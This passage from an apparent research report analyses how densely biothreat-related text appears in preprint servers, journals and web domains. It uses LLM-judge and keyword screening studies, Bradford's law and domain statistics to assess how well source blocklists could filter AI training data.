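The share of preprints flagged may also vary widely across the server. Sharma and colleagues downloaded each preprint's subject category and, if it was later published, the journal, but they report no breakdown by either. As an invented example, suppose one category held 5% of the preprints and 80% of the flagged ones. About 17% of that category would be flagged, and leaving it out would remove five other preprints for each flagged one, compared with 95 if the whole server were left out.

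### How far to trust the scores

Sharma and colleagues tested the judging on two control sets of 500 random preprints each, one from bioRxiv preprints without a keyword hit and one from arXiv, a server mostly for physics, mathematics and computer science. Averaged over all 17 criteria, the arXiv set scored 0.001 and the bioRxiv control set 0.020. The keyword hits scored 1.162 with GPT-4.1, so the judge does respond to subject matter. The paper also reports that every group differs significantly from random scoring, which would average 2.5, but this is a very easy test to pass, because a judge that gave every preprint zero would pass it too.

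The paper gives only the average score for the bioRxiv control set, not the number of preprints flagged, so it doesn't show how much the keyword search missed. An average of 0.020 over 17 criteria and 500 preprints comes to 170 points. A preprint is flagged if it scores at least 3 points on any one criterion, so anywhere from 0 to 56 of the 500 could have been flagged (calculated from the average). Because 50,352 preprints had no keyword hit, even five flagged by GPT-4.1 in the control set would suggest about 500 more on the server, nearly doubling the estimate of 548. The search probably did miss some, since it relied on exact terms and Sharma and colleagues accept that it overlooks work described in other words.

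They also measured how well the three runs agreed, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when runs agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no better than chance. By convention, 0.80 is enough for firm conclusions and 0.67 for tentative ones. With GPT-4.1, none of the 17 criteria reached 0.80, and eight reached 0.67, one of them only after rounding. The lowest value, 0.33, was for a governance criterion.

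A second judge, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, did no better overall. Its runs passed 0.80 on two criteria. According to a summary row in the paper's table, ten criteria reached 0.67 with this judge, but only five of the listed values do. Only three criteria reach 0.67 with both judges.

Disagreement between runs makes the count uncertain and probably too high. The number of preprints falls quickly as scores rise, so many more lie just below 3 than just above it. Random errors that are equally likely to raise or lower a score will therefore move more preprints above the threshold than below it. Averaging three runs reduces this effect but does not remove it. A model can also make the same mistake in all three runs, so good agreement would not prove the scores right.

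The choice of judge seems to matter even more. On the keyword hits, gpt-oss-120b gave an average score of 0.19, about a sixth of GPT-4.1's 1.162. Sharma and colleagues list both averages as evidence that their method separates relevant from irrelevant papers, but the difference between the averages comes from the judge. They report no flagged count for gpt-oss-120b. If its scores were consistently lower, it would flag far fewer than 232 papers, and the estimated density of the server would also fall.

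The higher average also fits poorly with the appendix. A mean of 1.162 over 17 criteria requires nearly 20 points per preprint, but the appendix shows that GPT-4.1 gave mostly zeros and that few preprints scored even 1 on a given criterion. The lower average fits those scores better. Zeros may have been handled differently in the two averages, but the paper gives no way to check.

### Three keyword lists on the same papers

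The CORD-19 screening shows the effect of the definition more clearly, because it applied three lists of increasing length to the same collection. *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment* (Meng and Zhang, 2025) presents tools meant to stop language models from helping with biological misuse. One of these tools cleans a dataset before training, and Meng and Zhang tried it on CORD-19.

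CORD-19 is broader than its subject suggests. A paper qualified if its title, abstract or body contained any of a few names for coronaviruses and the diseases they cause (Lo, Chandrasekhar and colleagues, 2020). A paper on running an operating theatre during the pandemic would therefore belong. The first release, in March 2020, had 28,000 papers, and by June there were over 140,000, more than half with full text. Virology was the largest field at 25.5%, but surgery made up 13.5%, internal medicine 10.4% and intensive care 9.2%.

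Meng and Zhang's program scanned every text field of every record and removed or redacted content on any match. The conference abstract of *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment* describes the three lists most clearly. The first is a short seed list of unambiguous signs of risk, which Meng and Zhang tuned to avoid false positives. The second is a human-compiled list of field-specific biosafety terms. The third combines their curated lists.

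The last column of this table shows what would be lost by leaving out all of CORD-19, calculated as if each list in turn were the correct definition of hazard.

| List | Share of CORD-19 removed | Benign papers lost per hazardous one if the whole collection goes |
|---|---|---|
| Short seed list | 0.46% | 216 |
| Human-curated list | 20.87% | 3.8 |
| All lists combined | 70.40% | 0.4 |

The combined list removes 153 times as much as the seed list. A developer who relied on the seed list would consider CORD-19 almost entirely harmless, while one who relied on the combined list would consider it mostly hazardous and might drop it with little regret.

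Meng and Zhang do not say which release they used, so the number of papers behind these shares is uncertain. Sketch Engine's *What is the COVID-19 corpus?* describes a text collection made from the final release, of June 2022, with more than 370,000 papers after duplicates were removed. The seed list would have removed about 640 papers from a release of 140,000, and the combined list about 99,000. For a release of 370,000, the figures would be about 1,700 and 260,000.

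Most of what the combined list removed was probably harmless. Virology, immunology, molecular biology and genetics together make up 50.1% of the collection in Lo and colleagues' breakdown. If Meng and Zhang's copy had the same mix, a list that removed every paper in those four fields would still have had to remove another 20% of the collection, from fields such as surgery and intensive care, to reach 70.40%. That is about two fifths of everything outside the four fields. Such a large share of papers on surgery or patient care can hardly be hazardous, so the combined list must have been matching words that are merely associated with the subject.

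The lower rates are harder to judge because Meng and Zhang did not have anyone read the removed papers, and they did not look for hazardous papers among those that stayed. They conclude that the middle list keeps most of the collection while removing risky content, but a removal rate alone supports only the claim that most of the collection was kept. The seed list may be as precise as they intended and still miss most hazardous papers. It might also flag harmless papers quite often, since a review of laboratory safety rules could well contain an unambiguous term for a risk.

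### Why the definition moves density so much

Hazardous biology and ordinary biology share most of their words, so adding one term to a blocklist can flag thousands more papers in a collection on a single subject. CORD-19 is an extreme case because Lo and colleagues used search terms to select its papers. A keyword blocklist that included all of those terms would flag nearly every paper, whatever it was about, and produce a "density" close to 100%.

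Document length, which also affected O'Brien and colleagues' filter, can matter a great deal when a single match is enough to flag a document. If a hypothetical term appeared in 1% of 200-word passages, an abstract of one passage would have a 1% chance of containing it. A full paper of 30 passages would have a chance of 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%, if the passages were independent. The true figure would be lower, because a paper that uses a term once is likely to use it again, but a collection of full texts will still look much more hazardous than the same papers stored as abstracts. Lo and colleagues also extracted each paper's bibliography. If Meng and Zhang's scan covered it, the program could have removed a paper because of the title of a work it cites.

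Because one criterion is enough to flag a preprint, adding criteria can only raise the share flagged, even though the preprints are no more dangerous. In the bioRxiv sample, 3.5% of preprints were flagged for the most common DURC criterion, 11.4% for at least one of the nine DURC criteria, and 23.2% for at least one of all 17 criteria.

The official definition of DURC has also changed. *Discerning dangerous gain of function* (Godbold, Sharkey and colleagues, 2026) describes the American rules since 2012. The original policy covered research with 15 pathogens and toxins that might lead to any of seven outcomes. The 2024 policy expanded this to over 100 pathogens and toxins and nine outcomes, but the government withdrew it in 2025 while implementation was pending. The current rule returns to the seven outcomes, applies them to any pathogen or toxin, and adds a condition that the research could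 have significant consequences for society. Sharma and colleagues took their nine DURC criteria from the 2024 policy. Screening under the current rule would cover more organisms but might flag fewer papers, depending on how strictly the judge read the new condition.

Godbold and colleagues also show that manual review can greatly reduce a keyword count. They found 20,099 PubMed records with "gain of function" in the title or abstract. The phrase refers to a genetic change that gives an organism a new ability, but in public debate it has come to mean risky work on pathogens. Nearly three quarters of the records were about human genes and mentioned no microbe. The team reviewed the other 5,346 by hand, starting with titles and software-extracted terms, and judged that 145 appeared to meet the seven DURC criteria. That is 0.7% of all the records, close to the 1% for bioRxiv, although the two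 collections have little in common.

Of the 145, 59 were reviews, commentaries or policy papers. The other 86, or 0.4% of the records, had experimental results. Of these, 47 were about drug resistance, mostly in natural samples of fungi and bacteria. Godbold and colleagues thought that only 15 of the remaining 39, or 0.07% of the records, really involved dangerous work. Any of the three percentages could be defended as the hazardous share of this literature. For training data, the one based on all 145 is the hardest to justify, because a commentary on a controversial experiment would not normally help anybody carry it out.

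Searching for "gain of function" also misses much of the relevant work. Godbold and colleagues picked out 62 papers from their own long-running collection. In each, a gene from one microbe gave another a trait that plays a part in disease. Some but not all of these papers would meet the DURC criteria. Only a dozen of the 62 use "gain of function" in the title or abstract. So a count based on a popular term can be too high, because it includes irrelevant uses, and still miss most of the papers it was meant to find.

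Expert review would be better than keywords, but experts have no agreed standard to apply. In *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2015), two microbiologists who wanted to reform the policy on such research, complained that the label had not made clear which research needs extra scrutiny. Godbold and colleagues cite reports that both researchers and officials at the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, have still had trouble applying the current criteria consistently.

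Journal editors have had similar difficulty identifying dual-use research. *One Study, Two Paths* (2012) surveyed 400 randomly chosen life-science journals. Of the 155 that replied, nine (5.8%) had reviewed a dual-use study in the previous five years. This is weak evidence that such studies are rare, because one editor had handled manuscripts that turned out to be dual-use without ever having heard the term. Editors who don't know the category will report too few cases, the opposite of the error that comes from using a long keyword list.

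All this makes an absolute density hard to interpret, but comparisons between sources are more robust. If a stricter definition removed nine tenths of the flagged documents from every source, each density would fall tenfold while each source's coverage stayed the same. Real changes in definition will not affect every source equally, but the comparison may still change less than the densities do. From O'Brien and colleagues' strongest filter to their weakest, the flagged share of their web stage fell ninefold, while the ratio between the later stage and the web stage only about doubled.

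Sharma and colleagues compared bioRxiv only with arXiv, and Meng and Zhang report results only for CORD-19, so neither study shows how its collection compares with the wider web. Running both methods on both collections and on a random sample of web pages would show whether the two collections stand out from the web by about the same factor under every definition of biothreat text or only under the loosest ones.

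## How research on one subject scatters across journals

A developer who wants to exclude scientific papers by source could block a list of journals. Librarians worked out long ago roughly how long such a list must be, when they were trying to buy as few journals as possible and still get most of the papers on a subject. They rely on Bradford's law of scattering, named after Samuel Bradford of the Science Library in London. Vickery (1948), in *Bradford's Law of Scattering*, traces the underlying counts to a January 1934 article in the journal *Engineering*.

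Journals can be ranked by how many papers each carries on one subject, and the ranking divided into zones with equal numbers of papers. The top zone is a small core of journals that *Global Trends in Application of Stereology as a Quantitative Tool* describes as "more particularly devoted to the subject". Each later zone needs more journals to supply the same number of papers. The journal counts grow roughly as 1 : n : n², where n, the Bradford multiplier, is the number of journals in one zone divided by the number in the zone before it.

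### What blocking the core removes and leaves

In this invented example, n is 5 and the core has 6 journals, so the middle zone has 30 and the outer zone 150. These 186 journals carry 900 papers on the subject, 300 in each zone, and each journal has printed 2,000 papers in total.

| Zone | Journals | Papers on the subject, per journal | Share of the subject removed once this zone is blocked too | Other papers lost per subject paper in this zone |
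|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 6 | 50 | 33% | 39 |
| Middle | 30 | 10 | 67% | 199 |
| Outer | 150 | 2 | 100% | 999 |

Blocking the core journals removes 300 papers on the subject and 11,700 others, and leaves 600 papers on the subject in the remaining 180 journals. Removing the next 300 requires blocking five times as many journals as are in the core, which also removes 59,700 other papers. Removing the last 300 also removes 299,700 others.

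The zones divide a smooth curve at arbitrary points. In this example, covering a fraction f of the subject's papers takes about 1.5 × (5³ᶠ − 1) journals, which gives 6 journals for one third of the papers, 36 for two thirds and 186 for all of them. Half of the papers would take about 15 journals and nine tenths about 114, so the last tenth is spread over the remaining 72 or so.

The algebra is easy to get wrong, and Vickery found a misunderstanding in the analysis published by Bradford and his collaborators. One possible mistake is to overlook that the multiplier n depends on the number of zones. Dividing the same 186 journals into six zones instead of three would lower n from 5 to about 2.2 (the square root of 5), even though each journal would contain the same papers. Multipliers from different subjects are therefore comparable only if the number of zones is the same.

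### Counts for three real subjects

Bradford's own bibliography of geophysics covered 326 journals, according to *Bradford's law* (2002), an entry in an online dictionary from NIST, the American standards institute. *Research Trends and Collaborative Patterns in Wolbachia and Aedes aegypti Studies* sorted 662 articles from 2000 to 2025 into three zones. The articles are about using *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that lives in insects, against a mosquito that spreads several viral diseases. This subject is benign, but closer to biosecurity than geophysics is. *Structural biases in digital health intervention and health equity research* sorted 4,677 articles on digital health in the same way. The multipliers in the table are calculated from the journal counts.

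| Subject | Core | Middle zone | Outer zone | n, core to middle | n, middle to outer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geophysics | 9 journals, 429 papers | 59 journals, 499 papers | 258 journals, 404 papers | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| *Wolbachia* and the mosquito | 7 journals, 216 papers | 43 journals, 223 papers | 183 journals, 223 papers | 6.1 | 4.3 |
| Digital health | 12 journals, 1,559 papers | 68 journals, 1,559 papers | 1,380 journals, 1,559 papers | 5.7 | 20.3 |

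The *Wolbachia* study claims a perfect fit, based on a predicted total of 232.63 journals and a true total of 233. This match is weak evidence for the law, because the multiplier is an average taken from the same data and errors in the separate zones cancel out in the total. The law predicts 36 journals in the middle zone, which had 43, and 189 in the outer zone, which had 183. NIST's entry describes the law as "not statistically accurate", though librarians commonly use it as a guideline.

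Digital health fits Bradford's law poorly. With a multiplier of 5.7, the outer zone should have about 390 journals, but it has 1,380, with barely more than one paper each. The law can therefore badly underestimate how widely the last third of a subject's papers are spread.

The pattern is more regular among the journals that publish the most papers on a subject. About a third of the papers appear in 3% of the journals for geophysics and for *Wolbachia*, and in under 1% for digital health. If biothreat text followed the same pattern, a developer could block about a third of the biothreat text in journals with a very short list, but would have to block hundreds of journals to exclude nearly all of it.

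### The tail of one field is the core of others

Eugene Garfield, who created the Science Citation Index, studied which journals scientists cited in 1969 and proposed what he called the law of concentration. It holds that the outer zone of one field's literature consists largely of the core journals of other fields. A fairly small set of journals from many disciplines can therefore meet most of the information needs of science as a whole.

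A long blocklist therefore does more damage than one would expect from the number of papers lost. Suppose one of the 150 outer journals in the invented example also belongs to the six-journal core of an unrelated field with the same pattern of scatter. Blocking it removes two papers on the subject the developer cares about and about 50 of the other field's 900 papers. If the 150 blocked journals include that field's entire core, the field loses 300 papers, a third of its total. Losing 300 papers spread across many fields would probably have much less effect on what a model learns.

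Blocking only the core journals can still remove unrelated science. *Comprehensive review of Wolbachia research (1936–2024)* found papers on the bacterium in 876 journals, and the core zone included large journals that publish every kind of science. Such journals can rank near the top for a subject simply because they publish so many papers. They have high coverage but very low density, so blocking them would remove mostly unrelated papers.

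Biothreat text also covers more than one subject, so a developer would need lists of the core journals in several fields. Garfield's law implies that these lists overlap, which makes the combined list shorter than the separate lists added together. But the journals that appear on several lists are likely to be the broad ones, whose loss would do the most harm to the training data.

### How many manuscripts journals have flagged

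Scatter studies count all papers on a subject, whether hazardous or not. Journals that screen manuscripts for dual-use risk provide a closer count of hazardous papers, and they flag very few. A group of editors agreed on voluntary guidelines for such screening in 2003. Rappert (2014) reports in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* that the journals of the American Society for Microbiology later sent 3 of a sample of 16,000 manuscripts for extra biosecurity review. Nature Publishing Group identified dual-use potential in 28 of 74,000 biology submissions between 2005 and 2008, and rejected none for that reason.

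The microbiology journals flagged about 1 in 5,300 manuscripts, roughly half the rate of the publisher that covers all of biology (about 1 in 2,600), although they might be expected to flag a larger share. The comparison is weak because the two publishers may have applied different standards and the numbers are very small. At the general publisher's rate, 16,000 manuscripts would yield six flags on average, and chance alone would produce three or fewer about one time in seven (calculated).

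Gordon, Casini and colleagues (2023), in *Biorisk Management Case Study*, describe how the American Society for Microbiology's 16 journals screen submissions. Software searches each manuscript for worrying keywords, and reviewers answer a set of questions about its dual-use potential. Flagged manuscripts go to the editor-in-chief and sometimes to a committee that includes current and former members of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government. The journals have never rejected or redacted a manuscript over dual-use concerns, though they have published some with an accompanying editorial.

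In a statement to a National Academies committee, Elisa Harris, a security scholar at the University of Maryland, gave similar figures for science more widely. Harris (2016) said the government asked the board to review only six manuscripts in its first decade or so. She knew of two that journal editors had rejected because they and the authors could not agree on what to redact, and one of those appeared elsewhere. In two other cases, the authors agreed to remove sensitive data before publication.

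Such counts probably miss hazardous papers. *One Study, Two Paths* describes a survey in which only 7.7% of the 155 journals that replied had a written dual-use policy, so most journals were not looking systematically. Editors could not depend on authors to raise concerns either. Harris cites seminars held between 2004 and 2008 with some 3,000 life scientists, very few of whom had thought about how others might misuse their work. She adds that researchers, their institutions and editors all have an interest in seeing research published. Rappert finds the low numbers remarkable because American funding for biodefence research rose by billions of dollars after 2001, much of it for the kind of work most likely to raise concern. He thinks the counts depend heavily on how reviewers identify and weigh risks, and that different procedures might produce a different pattern.

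GPT-4.1 would flag an estimated 1% of bioRxiv preprints, about 27 times the rate at which Nature Publishing Group's editors flagged manuscripts. Both rates could be reasonable for their purpose, because the editors were looking for manuscripts they thought needed special handling, a much narrower target than the model's. If the editors' rate were the true density of biothreat text, blocking that publisher's biology papers would remove about 2,600 benign papers for each hazardous one. These counts, like the bioRxiv and CORD-19 screenings, don't measure coverage.

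### Hazard need not follow the subject

Basing a blocklist on Bradford's law assumes that hazardous papers are spread across journals in the same way as other papers on their subject. The law doesn't support this assumption, because it only describes where papers on a subject appear, and a paper's hazard depends on its contents.

The inference is unreliable simply because hazardous papers are rare. Suppose that 9 of the 900 papers in the invented example are hazardous and that each is as likely as any other paper to appear in the core. The core would hold three of them on average, but there is a 14% chance that it holds one or none, and about the same chance that it holds five or more. So even if hazardous papers were spread across journals in the same way as the subject's other papers, a developer who blocked the core could remove more than half of the hazardous papers or almost none.

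Hazardous papers may also differ systematically from others in where they are published, though the direction is hard to tell. Hazardous work often requires a specialist laboratory, and specialists tend to publish in specialist journals, which would make the core hold more than its third. But a striking result may go to a general-science journal. Rappert recounts that the two manuscripts behind the best-known dispute over dual-use publication, which broke out in late 2011, were both submitted to such journals. That is weak evidence about hazardous papers in general, because a submission to a famous journal is more likely to start a public dispute. A scatter study of a hazardous subject would also miss any paper that contains a hazardous detail but is mainly about something else.

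The WMDP forget set allows a fairly easy test, at least for proxy knowledge. PubMed's records name each paper's journal, so a researcher could count the set's papers by journal and compare the counts with those for all PubMed papers on the same topics. If the core journals for those topics held a third of all the papers but half of the forget set, proxy knowledge would be more concentrated in those journals than research on the topics as a whole. The experts who picked the papers may have looked first in the journals they knew, which would bias the result.

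The Covid-19 pandemic shows that research on a subject can be far larger than the hazardous part of it. In *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research*, Musunuri, Sandbrink and colleagues (2021) counted articles published between January 2020 and early July 2021 that named Covid-19 or its virus in the title or abstract. The United States produced 52,281 and the United Kingdom 21,600. Musunuri and colleagues worry about the dual-use risks of some of this work, but they say that only a small fraction of it carries such risks. A developer who ranked journals by their number of pandemic papers would therefore be counting mostly harmless work. Much of it was clinical, as in CORD-19, so medical journals could rank high on the blocklist for reasons unrelated to weapons.

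Life-science preprints are far less scattered than journal papers, because a few prominent servers host most of them. Musunuri and colleagues suggest that screening for biosecurity risks on these servers could therefore have a large effect. If a developer blocks a journal, the training corpus may still contain preprints of its papers.

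## Which web domains carry scientific text

A journal blocklist works only if a developer knows which journal a document came from. For a page in a web crawl, the developer knows the web address, so the list has to name domains instead. Such a list can remove most scientific text only if most of that text is on domains that can be identified in advance and few copies are elsewhere.

### Thousands of large domains and millions of small ones

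Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, counted the domains in a cleaned corpus of 200 billion tokens from Common Crawl. About 18,500 domains, or one in 800, supplied more than 1,000 documents each, and the other 14.7 million supplied fewer. Someone who checked 1,000 domain names a day would finish the first group in under three weeks but need about 40 years for the rest.

These counts give only a rough idea of how the text is divided among domains. If the pages averaged 1,400 tokens, like the web pages in Olmo 3, the corpus would have about 140 million pages. The large domains would then hold at least 18.5 million of them, or 13%. Their true share is probably much higher, because some domains have far more than 1,000 pages.

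Even the largest domain makes up only a small part of a general web corpus. In C4, which was built from an April 2019 web crawl, the largest domain is a patent database. It supplies well under 1% of the documents, based on the counts in *What's In My Big Data?* (2023).

Corpora also differ in which domains they include. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) counted 15.9 million domains in C4, 33.2 million in RefinedWeb and 45.2 million in Dolma, which draws on crawls from 2020 to 2023. Only 10.1 million domains appear in all three. A developer who had checked every domain in C4 would have seen at most 35% of those in Dolma.

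Text in small languages is much more concentrated in a few domains. *FineWeb2* (2025) reports that in 70% of the 1,868 language-script combinations in its corpus, more than half the documents come from Bible or Wikipedia sites. A short list of domains would cover most of the text in such a language, but the long tail of smaller domains matters in English and other large languages, where most science is written.

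### Academic sites in two studies from 2024

Longpre and colleagues had people label websites by purpose as part of a study of which sites let AI developers use their text. The labels cover the 2,000 domains with the most tokens in each of the three corpora, and 2,000 domains drawn at random from those that all three share. The study is two years old, but it remains one of the few to use hand labels to compare large domains with the long tail.

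| Kind of site | Share of the top 100 domains | Share of the top 2,000 | Share of the random sample | Estimated share of tokens in the three corpora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 14.1% | 9.8% | 3.8% | 2.6–3.1% |
| Government | 3.2% | 2.8% | 1.1% | 0.8–0.9% |
| Encyclopedias and databases | 20.5% | 11.1% | 0.4% | 3.5–5.8% |
| News | 45.6% | 50.0% | 5.3% | 11.5–22.9% |
| Organisation and personal sites | 15.3% | 12.7% | 71.2% | 46.3–57.3% |
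| Blogs | 2.6% | 3.9% | 15.1% | 16.3–23.2% |
| Shops | 8.4% | 10.1% | 10.6% | 17.7–32.6% |

In Longpre and colleagues' table, the three rows for personal and organisation sites, blogs and shops add up to 97% of the random sample. This total may count some sites more than once, because a site could have several labels and the shares for all the labels add up to 113%. If every site had at least one label, the true figure is between 83.5% and 97% (calculated). Even at the low end of that range, most small domains have little to do with science.

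Most academic sites are not among the largest domains. About 200 of the top 2,000 domains in each corpus are academic, which is a higher share than the 3.8% found across the 10.1 million shared domains. But that 3.8% amounts to about 385,000 domains (300,000 to 470,000, allowing for sampling error), so a blocklist made from the largest domains would miss nearly all of them. The study does not show how academic tokens are divided between the 200 and the rest, which a developer would need to know to judge how much those omissions matter.

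The label "academic" also applies to a whole site, so it covers a university's timetables and press releases as well as its papers.

For *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024), Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA trained software to label individual web pages, instead of whole sites, by subject and type. They ran it on more than 90 Common Crawl snapshots, up to August 2023. Homepages, news articles and blogs made up over 65% of all documents. Science, law and finance were among the least common subjects.

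Science, health and law had the largest proportions of high-quality pages, and explanatory or news articles on science and health were the most likely to be rated high-quality. A developer who keeps only high-quality pages will therefore tend to raise the share of science in the training data. Parmar and colleagues also advise developers to add academic papers and other technical collections, because the web supplies so little scientific text.

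### Science and medicine in newer corpora

Later work confirms that quality filters increase the share of scientific text. Wettig and colleagues sorted their corpus into 24 topics and 24 formats, then applied two widely used filters. Both filters raised the shares of science and technology, health, politics and history among topics, and of academic writing, tutorials and question-and-answer forums among formats. One of these filters was used to build DCLM, the web corpus that O'Brien and colleagues used, so their web pages probably contained more science than a raw crawl would.

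The topics are too broad to locate biology. "Science and technology" includes engineering and mathematics, and "health" includes wellness advice and veterinary science. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a corpus of 24 trillion tokens, has finer labels modelled on library decimal codes. The first digit gives the broad subject, with 5 for science and natural history, and two further digits narrow it down. A researcher could use these codes and the page addresses to count every domain's pages on a given branch of biology, and so measure each domain's density and coverage for that subject.

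The most detailed recent figures come from *Where Does the Signal Live?* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which covers French text. The researchers wanted medical text to train a language model for a health company, so they classified all the French documents in three collections: web pages (FineWeb-2), PDF files found on the web (FinePDFs) and Wikipedia articles (FineWiki). They sorted the health documents into 15 kinds, including biomedical science, which means laboratory and preclinical research. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their figures.

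| French collection | Documents | Health | Science | Biomedical science, as a share of health documents | Biomedical science documents | Share of the whole collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 360 million | 5.3% | 1.1% | 2.7% | about 510,000 | 0.14% |
| PDFs | 27.3 million | 7.7% | 3.9% | 2.8% | about 60,000 | 0.22% |
| Wikipedia | 2.57 million | 1.5% | 7.3% | 23.9% | about 9,000 | 0.36% |

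Wikipedia has the highest density of biomedical science, but ordinary web pages hold 88% of the biomedical documents. By word count, web pages hold about 60% and PDFs about 38%, assuming biomedical documents are as long as other health documents in the same collection.

The table also shows that blocking medical sites would remove a lot of unrelated material. Among French web pages about health, 21.9% concern public health and policy, 19.9% are advice for patients and 14.5% are advertising. All three are far more common than biomedical science.

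These counts probably miss a lot of biology text. The first classifier gave each document only one subject, so a laboratory paper it labelled "science" was left out of the health set. The second classifier found only 69% of the biomedical documents in a test. Because researchers publish mostly in English, French figures may also understate how much research an English crawl contains.

Excluding a short list of English sites can remove a lot of medical text. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) examined what a developer loses by leaving out domains that opt out of crawling. The largest losses included nine medical domains, which together held about 10 billion tokens. Only two of the nine publish research journals, and the others are mostly written for the general public, so most of what such a list removes may be consumer health advice.

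### How much academic text a list of universities would cover

*RefinedGAW* (Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues, 2026) allows a rough test of a domain list. The team processed 26 crawls of German academic websites, made between 2012 and 2025. Each crawl started from about 150 domains, belonging to the institutions that can award doctorates, and stayed within them. The team used a language model to label every document, then compared these labels with the same model's labels for German text in general web collections.

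| German collection | Academic research, share of documents | Academic research, share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| University sites, web pages | 60% | 83% |
| University sites, PDFs | 66% | 84% |
| General web pages (FineWeb2) | 3% | 5.8% |
| General PDFs (FinePDFs) | 11% | about 32% |

The last two token shares are calculated. Academic research is 20 times as dense on university web pages as on general web pages. But two fifths of the pages on university sites are not academic research, and blocking the sites would remove those pages too.

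Idahl and colleagues do not report how much of the academic text in German FineWeb2 comes from the 150 domains, but their overlap figures allow an estimate. They found that 6.17% of the German university pages had the same address as a page in FineWeb2, and 11.32% had a probable near-copy there. The university pages hold 53.6 billion tokens of academic research. If the overlapping pages are typical of the university pages, they account for 3.3 billion to 6.1 billion of the 22.3 billion academic tokens in German FineWeb2, or 15% to 27%.

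So a list of nearly every German university might remove only about a fifth of the academic text on German web pages. This estimate could easily be too low. A single crawl reaches only about half the pages on these sites, and the project stopped visiting some repositories, which hold many papers. The chance of detecting a near-copy also depends strongly on a page's length. But the list would cover most academic text only if the true share were nearly twice the upper figure of 27%.

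File type separates academic text from other text more sharply than domain does. PDFs supply about 26% of the German tokens in the two general collections but 66% of the academic tokens. A developer who excluded all web PDFs would remove most academic text without having to list any domains, but would also lose many reports, manuals and official documents.

Academic text is spread unevenly across the university sites. Blocking the ten domains with the most text would remove 36% of the web-page tokens but only 5% of the pages, presumably because a few sites hold very long documents.

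### Galactica's attempt to find science by domain

Galactica was a language model for science that Meta released in 2022. Its developers wanted as much scientific text as they could get, so they had good reason to find the domains that carry it. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022), in *Galactica*, describe how they went about it:

1. They put together a rough set of 600 domains and used it to train a simple, fast classifier to recognise scientific web pages.
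2. They ran the classifier on Common Crawl to find domains that looked scientific.
3. They checked those domains by hand and kept 200 high-quality scientific and reference sites.
4. They took pages from the 200 sites and filtered them strictly, because the text extracted from the crawl was generally poor.

This produced 0.8 million documents, or about 4,000 per domain. A second list, of universities and other academic sites, supplied another 50,000 PDFs. The two lists together yielded 1.1 billion tokens, about 1% of the training corpus.

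By comparison, the corpus had 48 million papers and abstracts, totaling 88 billion tokens, from collections that Taylor and colleagues already knew about. Five of these collections supplied about 97% of those tokens. Scientific papers in named collections are therefore easy to find or exclude by source, while the few that a developer has to look for in a crawl are much harder.

The web may have more scientific text than the small yield suggests, because the strict filters removed an unknown amount and Taylor and colleagues took only PDFs from the academic sites. They also checked domains by hand for quality, so the count would leave out many scientific sites that failed the check.

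A list built this way would make a poor blocklist, because the text of every site it missed would stay in the corpus. A developer who is collecting science can miss a good site and lose only a little useful text. The 200 sites probably included well-known reference works and sites devoted to science. The list would miss papers on a scientist's personal page, explanations on a general forum, and science articles in newspapers, which mostly cover other subjects.

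Addresses alone are probably not enough to sort the remaining millions of domains automatically by subject. *FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026) used a table of 1.3 million address patterns for an easier task, assigning a country or region to each of 30.9 billion documents, and succeeded for 25.61% of them. Many addresses end in a country code, but few endings indicate a subject, so a similar method would probably label even fewer pages as biology. Software that reads a sample of pages from each domain should do better, as Galactica's classifier did, but for a domain with only three pages this amounts to reading the whole domain.

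### Copies on other sites

One paper can appear on many websites. The publisher has a page for it, and a public archive may hold the full text. The authors' universities may keep copies, a preprint server may have an earlier version, and readers may upload the file to a document-sharing site. News reports, lecture notes and forum answers may paraphrase its findings.

Blocking a publisher's site may remove the least informative copy of a paper, because a crawler that meets a paywall usually gets only the abstract but can often download the whole paper from a university repository. Longpre and colleagues found paywalls on 24.6% of the top 2,000 domains but only 1.6% of their random sample. O'Brien and colleagues found that the flagged web pages in their corpus were often papers or similar text, though they did not report which sites these came from.

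A count of copies per article in a web corpus would show how serious this problem is, but only indirect figures are available. Idahl and colleagues extracted text from 13.0 million different PDF files and found 10.6 million distinct texts, or 1.2 files per text. Their count covers only German academic sites and treats two copies as different texts if a single character differs. Some of the repeats may be new versions of a file at the same address. The overlap between university web pages and FineWeb2 is more informative. At least 45% of the pages with a probable near-copy in FineWeb2 had no page there with the same address (calculated), so a list of exact addresses would have missed those copies. Many of them may still be on the same domain.

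A blocklist that covers most copies of scientific papers can still fail to remove a paper that has even a few copies. Suppose that a fraction c of all copies are on listed domains and that each paper has k copies, placed independently. The list removes a paper completely only if all its copies are on listed domains, which has probability cᵏ. With c at 80%, the list completely removes 80% of papers that have one copy, but only 51% of those with three and 33% of those with five. The true figures are somewhat higher because copies are not placed independently, since some papers appear only on well-known sites.

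Deduplication can change the result a great deal, depending on when it happens. If a developer removes duplicates before applying the blocklist, only one copy of each paper remains, and blocking that copy removes the paper completely. The table assumes that the deduplication software recognises every copy.

| Copies of each paper | Blocklist first | Duplicates removed first, keeping a random copy | Duplicates removed first, keeping a copy on a listed domain if there is one |
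|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 51% | 80% | 99% |
| 5 | 33% | 80% | over 99.9% |

The last column works because one copy on a listed domain is enough to identify all the others. Some developers remove duplicates before applying a blocklist, and others do so afterwards. *CuraWeb* removed exact copies first, while *From Data to Device* describes blocklists as usually coming first. Developers also choose which copy to keep. Parmar and colleagues got slightly better models by keeping the copy from the older source, and Taylor and colleagues processed their files in a set order that gave some sources priority. Favouring copies on blocked domains would therefore need only a small change to existing tools.

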